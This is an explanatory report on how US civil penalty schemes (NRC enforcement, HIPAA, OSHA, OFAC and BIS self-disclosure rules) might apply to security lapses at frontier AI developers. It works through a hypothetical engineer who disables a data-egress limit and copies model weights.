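# Civil penalties for security lapses by AI developers, including deliberate violations by insiders

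## What is a civil penalty, and what is a security lapse at an AI developer?

A civil penalty is money that the state can make a person or company pay for breaking a legal rule, without first obtaining a criminal conviction. US agencies use civil penalties against companies that pollute rivers, expose patient records or break nuclear safety rules. Developers of advanced AI models hold the files that make up those models, and a thief who copies the files can run the models, which could also hurt people outside the company. A mix of recent AI statutes and older laws that legislators wrote with other industries in mind determines whether the state can fine a developer for guarding those files badly, and what happens when an employee breaks the security rules on purpose.

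### Civil penalties and other legal consequences

*Civil Money Penalties as a Sanction* (1972), a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that US statutes use "money penalty", "forfeiture" and "fine" for the same thing. A civil penalty is easier to identify by its procedure than by its name, as environmental law shows. EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement* explains that under the pollution statutes, a company is liable for a civil penalty because the violation happened, whatever it knew about the rule. A criminal case requires some level of intent, usually awareness of the facts that make up the violation. The government must show that its account is more likely true than not in a civil case, but must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. Only a criminal conviction can lead to prison. Fault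 does matter under other civil schemes, and many set higher penalties for wilful breaches.

An agency can often impose a civil penalty by its own order. In other cases the government has to sue, and the company may settle and pay without admitting that it broke the law. The EPA intends the payment to take back what the company gained by not complying and to reflect how serious the violation was.

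Damages, by contrast, go to whoever suffered the harm, and a court measures them by the loss, so a breach that has hurt nobody normally produces no claim worth bringing. Contract remedies are available only to the parties to the contract. For example, a customer might cancel an order or claim a refund because its supplier broke a promise about security. Injunctive relief is an order that requires a company to do something, such as install missing equipment, or to refrain from doing something. The company may have to pay nothing beyond the cost of complying. One breach can lead to several of these consequences at once.

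Civil penalties spread partly because the alternatives were awkward to use. ACUS's *Agency Assessment and Mitigation of Civil Money Penalties* (1979) says students of regulation turned to civil penalties after losing patience with "cumbersome" prosecutions, injunctions and licence removals. Closing a plant over a missing logbook is disproportionate, and a prosecutor may not want the case. An agency can match a fine to the seriousness of the breach.

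### Model weights

The asset at issue is a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that encode what it can do. RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights by the US policy research organisation RAND, treats them as the most important thing to protect because they are the product of expensive data, computing power and research. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these development costs, but to run the model he needs suitable hardware and a description of its structure, which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at 2024 prices.

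A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. The thief can duplicate the copy, remove its safeguards and use it out of the developer's sight, and later fixes to the developer's own version will not reach it. RAND counts at least one model, and arguably two, that ranked among the most capable of their time and had leaked irreversibly by 2024. By contrast, a developer can cut off misuse of a model on its own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, describes a reported incident of this kind from April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

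RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers a system can withstand. A system can probably stop amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic attacks by professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, and most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups at SL4. SL5, which RAND judged unattainable in 2024, is for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The threat model at SL2 excludes insiders (employees, contractors and others to whom the developer has given access), though RAND counts them among the biggest remaining risks at that level. The newsletter essay puts frontier developers, those building the most capable models, at roughly SL3. A later RAND report on protecting research know-how says only that most of them "might already" apply the measures of the lower levels. RAND offered the levels as information for security teams.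 They are not law, and a company does not violate anything merely by falling short of one.

### Four kinds of lapse

The simplest lapse is failing to set up a control. SL3, for example, calls for more than one person to approve sensitive dealings with the weights. A second kind is switching off a control that exists, which is harder for an outsider to spot because the policy documents and the last audit will both show it in place. A third is reporting an incident late or telling the authority something false, and a fourth is stealing the weights.

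These kinds of lapse overlap in practice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other US industries enforce security rules, describes what happened when the Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some contractors lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second check after a password. Those contractors were missing a control, and any that had certified that they used it had also made an inaccurate report.

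Theft alone is a poor basis for a penalty. If no company could reliably keep out a determined state in 2024, a developer might do everything a reasonable rule required and still have its model weights stolen. Another might neglect basic security for years without losing anything. A rule that penalises missing or disabled controls applies to the negligent developer before any harm occurs, which matters when the harm can't be reversed.

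Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme that grades AI developers' violations by severity. Documentation gaps and late incident reports are moderate violations, with penalties of $100,000 to $500,000 each. Repeated failure to put core controls in place is significant and carries a penalty of up to $10 million. Systemic failure, wilful negligence and the compromise of sensitive systems are critical, with penalties that start at $10 million and grow daily until the developer fixes the problem. The sums are illustrative, and no legislature has enacted them. The scheme has no obvious tier for a case where one employee deliberately turns off a single control. This is not a repeated failure by the company, and whether it is wilful negligence depends on whether the employee's intent is attributed to the company.

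### What a licensing regulator adds

A licensing regulator is an agency whose permission a company needs to operate. It sets conditions, inspects the company for compliance, and can withdraw permission if the company doesn't comply. The standard example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants. Mitch and colleagues describe how the NRC requires operators to report events that could compromise security, sends inspectors when such events are serious or keep recurring, and can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. When the NRC fines an operator, it usually knows the plant already, and the operator knows that its licence is also at risk.

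No US agency has this role for AI developers in general. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits how officials may read the order, but it does not stop Congress from creating a licence. In November 2026, compulsory federal rules for frontier developers were still only bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

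Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, disputes that the arrangement is voluntary in practice and calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. He may be right about the pressure on companies that want to release a model. But the administration had not published the framework when he wrote in October. A company cannot easily breach a security rule it has had no chance to read, so an unpublished framework is a weak basis for a fine.

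The state can impose penalties without a licensing system. The federal health department enforces data security rules on more than a million health care providers, insurers and related businesses. That is far too many to inspect routinely, so it relies on complaints, breach reports and occasional audits. Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. When the department began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance. Frontier AI developers would be easier to inspect because there are few of them, but a regulator would still need the authority to do so.

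### Why fine a company for losing its own property?

A developer already has good reasons to guard a product that cost it a hundred million dollars or more. But if a criminal group uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the damage falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. Economists call this an externality, and it is the usual argument for the state to impose penalties as well. Mitch and colleagues find the same reasoning behind the rules for nuclear reactors and high-risk chemical plants; more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a chemical plant.

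Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $300 million, the safeguard saves it an average of $6 million a year, so the company will not buy it. If a theft would also cost outsiders $2 billion, the safeguard saves them an average of $40 million a year. The total saving of $46 million exceeds the safeguard's cost, but the company still has no reason to buy it. An expected penalty of a little over $4 million a year for going without the safeguard would make buying it the cheaper choice. In general, the company chooses its security spending *s* to minimise *s* + *p*(*s*)*L*, where *p* is the chance of theft and *L* is the company's own loss. The total cost to everybody is *s* + *p*(*s*)(*L* + *E*), where *E* is the loss to outsiders. The larger *E* is relative to *L*, the further the company's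 spending falls below the level that would minimise the total cost.

Competition can widen the gap, because a developer that expects its rivals to skimp on security may see it as an unacceptable delay. On the other hand, the leading developers are rich and technically able, they have published security commitments, and a leak would embarrass them. Strict rules also burden small companies the most and may help foreign competitors that don't face such rules.

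The weak point in the argument is *E*. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent to show how a security lapse at an AI company could seriously harm society, and how strict the rules should be depends heavily on what one believes about that risk. The externality argument therefore supports some penalty but doesn't determine the amount. It also concerns what companies spend on security, and an engineer who turns off a safeguard is not weighing the company's security budget. A fine on the employer changes the engineer's behavior only if the employer responds by supervising him better or making the safeguard harder to turn off.

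### A worked case

The following case is invented. An engineer works for a US developer of frontier models that holds no licence, because none exists.

In Version A, the engineer wants to finish an experiment. She knowingly disables a limit on outgoing data and moves a model's weights to a server the company has not approved for them. The company's own audit finds this 40 days later, and nothing has leaked.

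In Version B, the same engineer copies the weights to take to a competitor.

The limit in Version A is a real type of control. Weights can run to terabytes, so a cap on how fast data may leave a system makes them slow to steal, and RAND includes hardware-enforced caps at SL4. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these caps. Some called them an excellent safeguard, while others said they were ineffective and got in the way of legitimate work, which is roughly the engineer's complaint. She leaves behind a second, less secure copy, and RAND points out that such a copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. The company was exposed to theft for 40 days, but no theft happened, so nobody has damages to claim. The company gained by finishing an experiment sooner, but that gain is hard to value in money.

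Version B more closely resembles real cases. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while maintaining ties to two Chinese companies. The material covered designs and software rather than model weights. That autumn, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that initial forensic reviews found no evidence that he took weights. Both are criminal cases against individuals, with the employer as the victim. In a civil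 penalty case, the employer would be the defendant and would have to answer for how it guarded what the employee took.

The scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch would treat the two versions oddly. Its regulator normally begins with a corrective action plan and fines the developer only if it fails to carry out the plan. In Version A, the company could restore the limit, delete the extra copy and probably pay nothing, even though the breach was deliberate. In Version B, the competitor might still have the weights even if the company tightened every control.

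## How do established penalty schemes treat wilful and repeated violations?

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has graded deliberate violations for decades and publishes its method in unusual detail. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, told licensees in 1973 that it would sort violations into three severity categories. A 1980 revision added a procedure for calculating fines based on factors including the violation's duration, how it came to light and whether it was wilful. This history comes from the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, the staff paper behind the latest changes.

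The NRC's current enforcement policy took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026). In *SECY-24-0009*, Chairman Wright had voted for the staff's draft with some edits, and Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025) relayed the full Commission's approval in November 2025. Enforcement staff also use a longer manual, which the agency revised in July 2026 to match the policy (NRC, *Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026). The policy is not a regulation, and the Commission may depart from it when a case warrants it.

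### Severity levels

NRC staff assign each violation a severity level based on its actual consequences, its potential consequences, whether it hampered the agency's oversight, and whether it was wilful. Level I is for violations that had, or could have had, serious consequences for safety or security. Level II is for significant consequences and level III for moderate ones. Level IV is for violations that are of more than minor concern but had little potential for harm. Anything less serious is a minor violation, which the company must correct but which doesn't normally lead to enforcement.

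The NRC considers a civil penalty for every violation at levels I to III. A level IV violation normally leads to a notice or just an entry in an inspection report.

The staff paper ranks potential consequences by degree. They are substantial in a near miss, where only luck prevented harm. A case in which most or all barriers were gone but only limited harm was possible ranks lower. If at least one reliable barrier remained, the potential consequences are low. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and other commenters complained that the draft was loosely worded, and one commenter doubted that the NRC's regional offices would apply terms such as "realistic likelihood" consistently. The staff replied that the definitions supplement, rather than replace, a long list of examples.

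Suppose an agency with the NRC's rules licensed the developer in Version A. It would first ask what protected the unapproved server. If the copied weights were encrypted and outsiders had no route to the machine, a reliable barrier remained, and the breach looks like level IV before the agency considers the engineer's intent. If the server was open to the internet, only luck kept thieves out. The agency would also consider how long the security system could not do its job. A "relatively short period" suggests level III, and an "extended period" suggests level II. The general definitions give no number of days for either, so 40 days could be argued both ways.

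### What wilfulness means and what it changes

The NRC's definition of wilfulness covers deliberate violations, careless disregard for requirements, and falsification of information. A technician acts wilfully if she props a door open knowing that the rules forbid it, and probably also if she suspects there is a rule and doesn't check, but not if she simply forgets to lock the door.

The text that Wright approved reads, "The Commission cannot tolerate willful violations." The agency cares about intent because its inspectors see only part of what happens at a site and depend on licensees to keep honest records and report problems. A person who knowingly breaks rules therefore damages this system as well as the particular safeguard.

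To decide how far wilfulness should raise the severity, staff look at:

- the person's position, training, experience and responsibilities
- the actual or potential consequences of the underlying breach
- whether the person acted deliberately or with careless disregard
- any economic or other advantage gained.

These factors have no fixed weights. In Version A, the engineer acted deliberately and gained time on an experiment, both of which count against leniency. Her position is harder to judge because she manages nobody, but she had access to the company's most sensitive asset and had presumably been trained to handle it.

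Under the revised policy, violations "committed willfully" are typically at least level III. NEI had asked the agency to keep the old wording, which did not mention wilfulness in this passage. The NRC staff replied that the addition makes clear that wilful violations involving licensee *officials* will typically be level III, which is narrower than the policy's wording. The engineer's breach would typically be level III under that wording, but she is probably not an official, so it could be level IV under the staff's explanation. The NRC can also treat some isolated acts by junior employees more leniently.

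At nuclear power plants, the NRC gives most inspection findings a colour, from green to red according to risk, and does not normally fine the operator unless the violation had actual consequences. Wilful violations receive a severity level, either instead of a colour or in addition to one, which makes a fine possible. Commenters objected that using both systems counts one event twice. The staff answered that the practice was already in the agency's directives. Commissioner Crowell (2025), in *SECY-24-0009*, supported using both systems for wilful violations, arguing that such violations go to the core of the agency's mission.

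Wilfulness can have consequences other than financial penalties. If a violation was wilful, the NRC can order an immediate stop to an activity or an immediate suspension of a licence, without a prior hearing. It can also treat a trivial violation as more than minor if the licensee refuses to correct it within a reasonable time.

### How the courts define a wilful violation

The NRC's "careless disregard" resembles a test that the US Supreme Court has used for other statutes. *McLaughlin v. Richland Shoe* (1988) concerned the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, which gives workers and the government an extra year to sue if the employer's violation was wilful. The Court held that a violation is wilful if the employer knew that the statute prohibited its conduct or showed reckless disregard for whether it did. It rejected a looser test that required only that the employer knew the statute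 might apply.

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about credit reports, the Court again held that wilfulness includes recklessness. But it found that a company that had misread the statute was not reckless, because its reading was not objectively unreasonable. The text was unclear, and neither the appeals courts nor the responsible agency had given guidance against that reading.

Neither case was about a fine payable to the state, and a legislature can define wilfulness differently in a new law, but the cases show two difficulties for AI security. First, a new statute will have few court decisions or agency guidelines to explain it, so a developer that adopts a convenient reading of an unclear duty may have a good defence under *Safeco*. Second, under *McLaughlin*, wilfulness depends on whether the violator knew, or recklessly ignored, that the *statute* prohibited the conduct. The engineer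 in Version A knew that she was breaking a company rule, but she may not have known that any law required the company to limit outgoing data. A legislature could narrow that gap by making the developer's written security plan legally binding and requiring the developer to tell staff so.

### From a severity level to a fine

The NRC redesigned its penalty process in 1995. Its aims included rewarding companies that find problems before an accident reveals them, and focusing on licensees that had several enforcement actions in a short time (Federal Register, 1998). A staff review of the first two years concluded that the new process had made enforcement more predictable and consistent. The August 2025 edition of the policy (NRC, 2025) still presents the same basic structure as a flow chart, and the 2026 revision keeps its four decision points.

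Staff first ask whether the company has had an "escalated" enforcement action in the past two years, or between the last two inspections if that period is longer. Escalated actions include fines, certain orders, and notices for violations at levels I to III. If the company has had none in that period and the current violation is a non-wilful level III, staff skip the next question.

Otherwise the NRC asks whether the company deserves credit for identifying the violation. It normally does if the company or its contractor found the problem before the problem caused an event. Problems found through audits, tests and routine monitoring all count. If an NRC inspector found the problem, the company can still get credit if it couldn't reasonably have found it earlier. The company has to make the case for credit itself, as the agency won't search for evidence on its behalf.

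For every violation at these levels, staff then ask whether the company corrected it promptly and comprehensively. A company that did not always faces at least the base penalty, which is the normal amount for a violation of that severity by that type of licensee. Finally, staff can raise or lower the result at their discretion.

Before that last step there are only three possible outcomes, namely no penalty, the base penalty and twice the base penalty. The arithmetic is simple. Let *B* be the base penalty, let *i* be 1 if the company earns identification credit and 0 if it does not, and let *c* be the same for corrective action. For a wilful violation at levels I to III, the penalty is

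(2 − *i* − *c*) × *B*.

For a non-wilful level III violation by a company with a clean record, it is

(1 − *c*) × *B*.

For a level III violation, wilfulness raises the company's penalty by (1 − *i*) × *B*, which is one base penalty if the company does not earn identification credit and nothing if it does. Intent may have raised the violation to level III in the first place, but after that its only effect is to penalise the company for not having found the problem.

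### The amounts

Base penalties depend on the type of licensee and the severity level of the violation. They are highest for operations that have large quantities of nuclear material or where a release would do the most damage. Ability to pay is a secondary consideration. The agency does not want a fine to put a licensee out of business or weaken its ability to work safely, and it uses orders rather than fines when it wants to stop an activity.

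The NRC staff paper gives $8,750 as the lowest fine that any licensee would incur through the normal calculation. This is half the amount for the smallest class of licensee, because staff apply a multiplier of 50 per cent at the lowest severity that attracts a fine. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) puts the statutory maximum at $372,240 per violation per day, unchanged from the year before. The NRC cannot exceed this daily limit for a single violation, even when it uses discretion.

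Congress requires agencies to adjust these sums for inflation, and the old policy was inconsistent about which year's amount applied. The NRC now uses the amount in force when it assesses the penalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a law firm's summary of the revision. A violation that stays hidden for years is therefore penalized at the current amount, not the lower one in force when it occurred.

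### Version A under the NRC's rules

To put figures on Version A, suppose the imaginary AI regulator sets its highest base amount at the NRC's statutory maximum of $372,240 and halves it for level III violations. If it classifies the engineer's breach as level III, the base penalty is $186,120. Suppose also that the company has a clean record.

| Who found the breach? | How did the company correct it? | Penalty in Version A | Penalty for a non-wilful level III breach |
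|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Promptly and comprehensively | None | None |
| The company | Too slowly or too narrowly | $186,120 | $186,120 |
| An inspector, when the company should have found it | Promptly and comprehensively | $186,120 | None |
| An inspector, when the company should have found it | Too slowly or too narrowly | $372,240 | $186,120 |

In the case described, the company's own audit found the breach before anything leaked. That would normally earn identification credit even if the company had missed earlier chances to find the breach, such as an alert about an unusually large transfer. The 40 days don't count against the company on identification. They also don't make the correction late, because under the revised policy staff normally measure promptness from the day the company first became aware of the problem.

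The outcome then depends on how well the company corrects the violation. Restoring the limit and deleting the second copy would bring it back into compliance, but NRC staff also ask why the violation happened and whether the same weakness exists elsewhere. A comprehensive correction would probably mean finding out how one engineer could switch off the limit alone, closing that route on every system that holds weights, and checking for other stray copies. The NRC also expects the response to a wilful violation to be serious enough to deter other employees. A company that only reprimanded the engineer and restored the limit would risk the base penalty.

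If the company did all this well, it would normally receive a notice of violation and no fine. Crowell observed that the agency would treat a wilful violation very differently from one that a licensee discovered in good faith. Version A is both, since the engineer broke the rule deliberately and her employer discovered the breach in good faith, and the outcome under the flow chart favours the employer.

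One argument for that result is that fining a company after an honest audit would give it a reason to audit less. The company can't undo the engineer's decision, but it can decide how hard to look for such breaches and what to do when it finds one. However, it might then tolerate engineers routinely bypassing controls, as long as it cleans up after each audit. The NRC relies mainly on discretion to address this problem.

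### Discretion, daily penalties and lost material

NRC staff may impose or increase a fine when the normal calculation produces no fine or only the base penalty and they think this understates the safety significance of the case. The developer in Version A therefore could not count on avoiding a fine. If someone wilfully operates without the required NRC licence and there is any sign that they did so for economic gain, the agency may fine them regardless of the flow chart, normally up to three times the base penalty. No equivalent rule covers a licensee's employee who bypasses a control to save time.

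In practice, serious cases usually end without a fine. Of the NRC's 71 escalated actions in 2025, 56 (79 per cent) were notices of violation with no civil penalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Twelve carried fines, two fewer than in 2024, and two of the twelve involved wilfulness. The agency sees the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that most licensees find and correct violations themselves. It is unclear from these figures how often a wilful violation leads to a fine, since some of the 56 notices may also have involved wilfulness.

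Fines can grow quickly if a known violation continues. The NRC may treat each day as a separate violation when a licensee knew of a problem of at least severity level III, had a clear opportunity to prevent, identify and correct it, and failed to do so. Staff weigh the consequences, the duration, the role of management, whether the continuing violation was wilful, and whether it recurred because an earlier correction was inadequate. They calculate the first day's penalty as usual, then add a daily amount, which can be below the statutory maximum, for some or all of the remaining days.

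In Version A, daily penalties depend on when the *company* knew of the breach. If it learned of the breach from the audit on day 40 and acted at once, there is little basis for them. If a manager noticed on day 10 and let the experiment continue, the regulator could charge for as many as 30 further days. At $372,240 a day, that comes to about $11.2 million on top of the first day's penalty. The engineer knew from the start, but whether her knowledge counts as the company's is a question of attribution.

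The closest parallel to Version B is the NRC's rule on lost radioactive material, which is stricter than its treatment of most other violations. The rule dates from 2000, after careless owners let industrial gauges containing radioactive sources end up in scrap and steel mills melted some of them down. If a licensee fails to recover lost material in good time and the violation is serious enough for escalated enforcement, NRC staff will not usually give credit for corrective action and will normally impose a fine. For some material, the fine is about three times the cost of proper disposal, so that dumping a source is never cheaper than lawful disposal. A licensee that recovers the material quickly, with little or no risk to the public, can still get credit and may pay nothing.

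By analogy, the developer in Version A has recovered its material if it deletes the second copy and can show that nobody else took one. In Version B it may be unable to recover the weights, so it would normally pay under a rule like this one even if it responded perfectly. A penalty set as a multiple of disposal costs would not suit model weights, because deleting a file costs almost nothing and the cost of proper disposal is unrelated to the damage a stolen copy could do.

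### Two statutes with harsher treatment of fault

Other US schemes vary the penalty with the violator's state of mind. In 2009 Congress divided civil penalties under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers the security of health records, into four tiers by fault. The minimum per violation was $100 where the organisation did not know of the violation and could not reasonably have known, $1,000 where there was reasonable cause but no wilful neglect, $10,000 for wilful neglect corrected within 30 days, and $50,000 for wilful neglect not corrected in that time. Wilful neglect means a conscious, intentional failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty to comply. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts.

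As in the NRC's process, prompt correction lowers the penalty. But it moves a case of wilful neglect down only one tier, and the statute requires the health department to impose a penalty for wilful neglect. If a regulator treated Version A as wilful neglect by the company, the company would still owe a penalty after a perfect response within 30 days, though the amount for a single violation would be small for a frontier developer. The law also caps the total for violations of the same requirement in one calendar year, originally at $1.5 million, so an organisation that has reached the cap pays nothing more for further breaches of that requirement that year.

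An employer that "willfully or repeatedly" violates the Occupational Safety and Health Act faces a maximum penalty ten times that for an ordinary serious violation. Before inflation adjustments, Congress had set these maximums at $70,000 and $7,000. It also set a minimum of $5,000 for wilful violations, but none for repeated ones. Under the NRC's flow chart, the penalty never exceeds twice the base amount, and there is no minimum for wilfulness.

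Officials still have to decide how much of a higher maximum penalty to use, and a tenfold range leaves them more to decide than the NRC's three outcomes do. That range also gives the company more reason to contest a finding that a violation was wilful, because so much money depends on it. In the NRC's process, a company that found and fixed a level III violation has no immediate financial reason to dispute its employee's intent, although it may still care about its reputation and record.

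### When does a second violation count as a repeat?

A scheme that penalizes repeat violations must specify how far back officials look and how similar the two violations must be. The NRC has two different tests for repetition.

The first decision point in the flow chart concerns the company's record. Any escalated action in the two-year look-back period counts, even if it involved a different kind of violation or another part of the company's operations. If the company found the earlier violation itself, the period starts when it became aware of a problem that needed correcting. If the NRC found it, the period starts when the agency put the company on notice. The period typically ends on the date of the new violation. A level III notice without a fine is still an escalated action, so the developer in Version A would pay nothing but would no longer have a clean record. If an inspector then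 found a non-wilful level III violation within two years, prompt correction alone would no longer guarantee that the developer avoided a fine.

A bad record and a wilful violation have the same effect in the flow chart. Either one raises the question of whether the company identified the violation itself, and having both does not multiply the penalty. A company with a history of escalated actions could commit another wilful violation, find it, fix it thoroughly and again pay no penalty, unless staff used their discretion.

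The other test is whether a violation is "repetitive", meaning that the company's corrective action for a previous violation could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. The earlier finding will typically fall within the past two years or the period between the last two inspections, whichever is longer. A company can lose the lenient treatment it would otherwise get at level IV if the violation is repetitive, and repetition also counts in favour of daily penalties. A similar earlier violation can also count as a missed opportunity to spot the problem, which weakens the case for identification credit when an inspector finds the new one.

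Suppose a second engineer deliberately takes weights out of a protected system a year after Version A. If she does it by switching off the same limit on another cluster, and the company had promised to require two people's approval for such changes everywhere but didn't, the new breach is repetitive. If the company had properly introduced that requirement and she carried the weights out on a storage device instead, the earlier correction could not reasonably have been expected to stop her, because she exploited a different weakness.

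The test has a gap, because a company could argue that its first correction was too narrow for anyone to expect it to prevent the next violation. The rule on comprehensive correction partly closes this gap, since a correction that narrow should have cost the company at least the base penalty the first time. This depends on the agency noticing how narrow the correction was when it closed the first case.

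Workplace safety law instead defines repeated violations by similarity. In *Potlatch* (1979), the commission that hears appeals in these cases held that a violation is repeated if the same employer already has a final order against it for a substantially similar one. The government doesn't have to show that a better response to the earlier violation would have prevented the later one. This makes repetition easier to prove, but whether a violation counts as repeated depends on how broadly officials describe it. Almost every later security lapse would be a repeat if the violation were described as "failure to protect model weights", but the case of the engineer with the storage device could be a first offence if the description were "disabling the limit on outgoing data".

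The 2026 revision largely kept the NRC's definition of "repetitive" and defined two related terms that staff had interpreted inconsistently. An "isolated" violation is an anomaly in an otherwise correctly run programme. A "programmatic" violation concerns the framework that keeps a company safe and compliant, including its procedures, training and supervision. One engineer switching off one limit looks isolated. If the audit in Version A had found that any engineer could do the same without approval, the company would also have a programmatic problem, even if nobody had broken the rule before.

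## How much does reporting one's own violation reduce the penalty?

The NRC gives a company credit for finding its own violation. Other agencies reduce the penalty for reporting one, which lawyers call voluntary self-disclosure. Three US schemes, for economic sanctions, export controls and pollution, have published discounts that are detailed enough to calculate the reduction.

### The sanctions office's grid

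The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, enforces US sanctions, which forbid dealings with certain countries, companies and people. Under its enforcement guidelines in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the base penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and whether the case is "egregious". An egregious case is a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response.

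Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum penalty for one violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC raised the fixed figure from $368,136 to $377,700 in January 2025. The new figure still applies because the White House budget director, Russell Vought, cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), Vought explained that a government shutdown had left agencies without the October 2025 price data needed for the formula.

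Suppose a US company sells $150,000 of software to a buyer on the sanctions list. If the case is not egregious and the company discloses the sale, the base penalty is half the transaction value, or $75,000. If the company doesn't disclose it and OFAC finds out, the base penalty comes from a stepped schedule and is $200,000 for a sale of this size. In an egregious case, the base penalty is the statutory maximum, or half that if the company discloses. The guidelines cap the base penalty in ordinary cases but not in egregious ones, so the pattern differs for larger sales.

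| Type of case | Base penalty on a $150,000 sale | Base penalty on a $2 million sale |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $75,000 | $188,850 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $200,000 | $377,700 |
| Egregious, disclosed | $188,850 | $2 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $377,700 | $4 million |

A wilful violation is not automatically egregious, but OFAC puts particular emphasis on wilfulness and on what the company knew, which mainly means what its managers knew. If a sales manager approved the $150,000 sale knowing that the buyer was on the list, OFAC could well call the case egregious, and the penalty after disclosure would rise from $75,000 to $188,850. That is close to what a careless company would pay if it didn't disclose the sale and OFAC found out. On the $2 million sale, the wilful company that discloses would pay more than five times as much as the careless one that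 OFAC catches.

OFAC then adjusts the base amount. It normally takes up to 25 per cent off for a first violation in five years, which could reduce the $75,000 to $56,250. A company that did not disclose but cooperates substantially once OFAC is investigating normally gets 25 to 40 per cent off. If OFAC subtracts the maximum for both, 65 per cent in total, from the $200,000, that company pays $70,000. The company that disclosed may also get a further reduction for cooperating, but the gap between the two penalties can be much narrower than in the grid.

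OFAC treats a disclosure as voluntary only if the company comes forward before, or at the same time as, any federal, state or local agency discovers the violation. The company's account must also be accurate and complete enough for OFAC to understand what happened. An employee who tells OFAC without senior management's authorisation does not earn the company the discount. Under these rules, the developer in Version A would probably lose its discount if one of the engineer's colleagues went to the authority first.

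The grid would also need a new starting point for security lapses, because half of it depends on the value of a transaction and the engineer in Version A sold nothing. When there is no price, OFAC can use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit, but estimates of either would be close to guesses for a file that moved between two of the company's servers.

### Export controls and the decision to stay silent

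The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces controls on exports of sensitive goods and technology, sorts cases in the same way. Its guidelines, however, set only a ceiling on the base penalty in each of the four categories. In a case that is not egregious, the base penalty is up to half the transaction value with disclosure and up to the full value without it. In an egregious case, it is up to half the statutory maximum with disclosure and up to the full maximum without it. The statutory maximum is again the greater of a fixed sum and twice the transaction value. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, puts the fixed sum at about $374,000.

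If a firm uncovers a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it, BIS also treats this as an aggravating factor. On its own, this rule could discourage firms from looking for violations, because it doesn't apply to a firm that never found one. BIS partly offsets this by giving weight to a compliance programme that uncovered the problem.

It is unclear whether failing to disclose a violation can also make a case egregious. The guidelines list this failure under Factor D, and they give Factor D "substantial weight" in deciding whether a case is egregious. But the passage that assigns this weight calls Factor D "individual characteristics", which is now the heading of Factor E, so a company could argue that the weight belongs to Factor E.

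Alvarez & Marsal describe a $252 million settlement in February 2026 over semiconductor equipment that reached a restricted Chinese company through a South Korean subsidiary. The settlement was the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value, which implies exports of about $126 million. If a company had voluntarily disclosed the same exports, its base penalty would have been at most $126 million.

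But disclosure does not guarantee a waiver. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thinks BIS's settlement with Exyte confirms that the agency will fine companies that report their own violations if the case involves a major policy concern such as semiconductors, particularly if their compliance programmes were weak. The firm adds that if the government punishes self-reporting more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally.

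For wilful violations, the threat of prosecution may matter more than the civil discount. Under a Justice Department policy of March 2026, prosecutors presume that they will not charge a company that reports its violation to them, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. According to the law firm Steptoe's note *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*, the presumed outcome used to be a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to charge the company in return for its promises.

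### The Audit Policy

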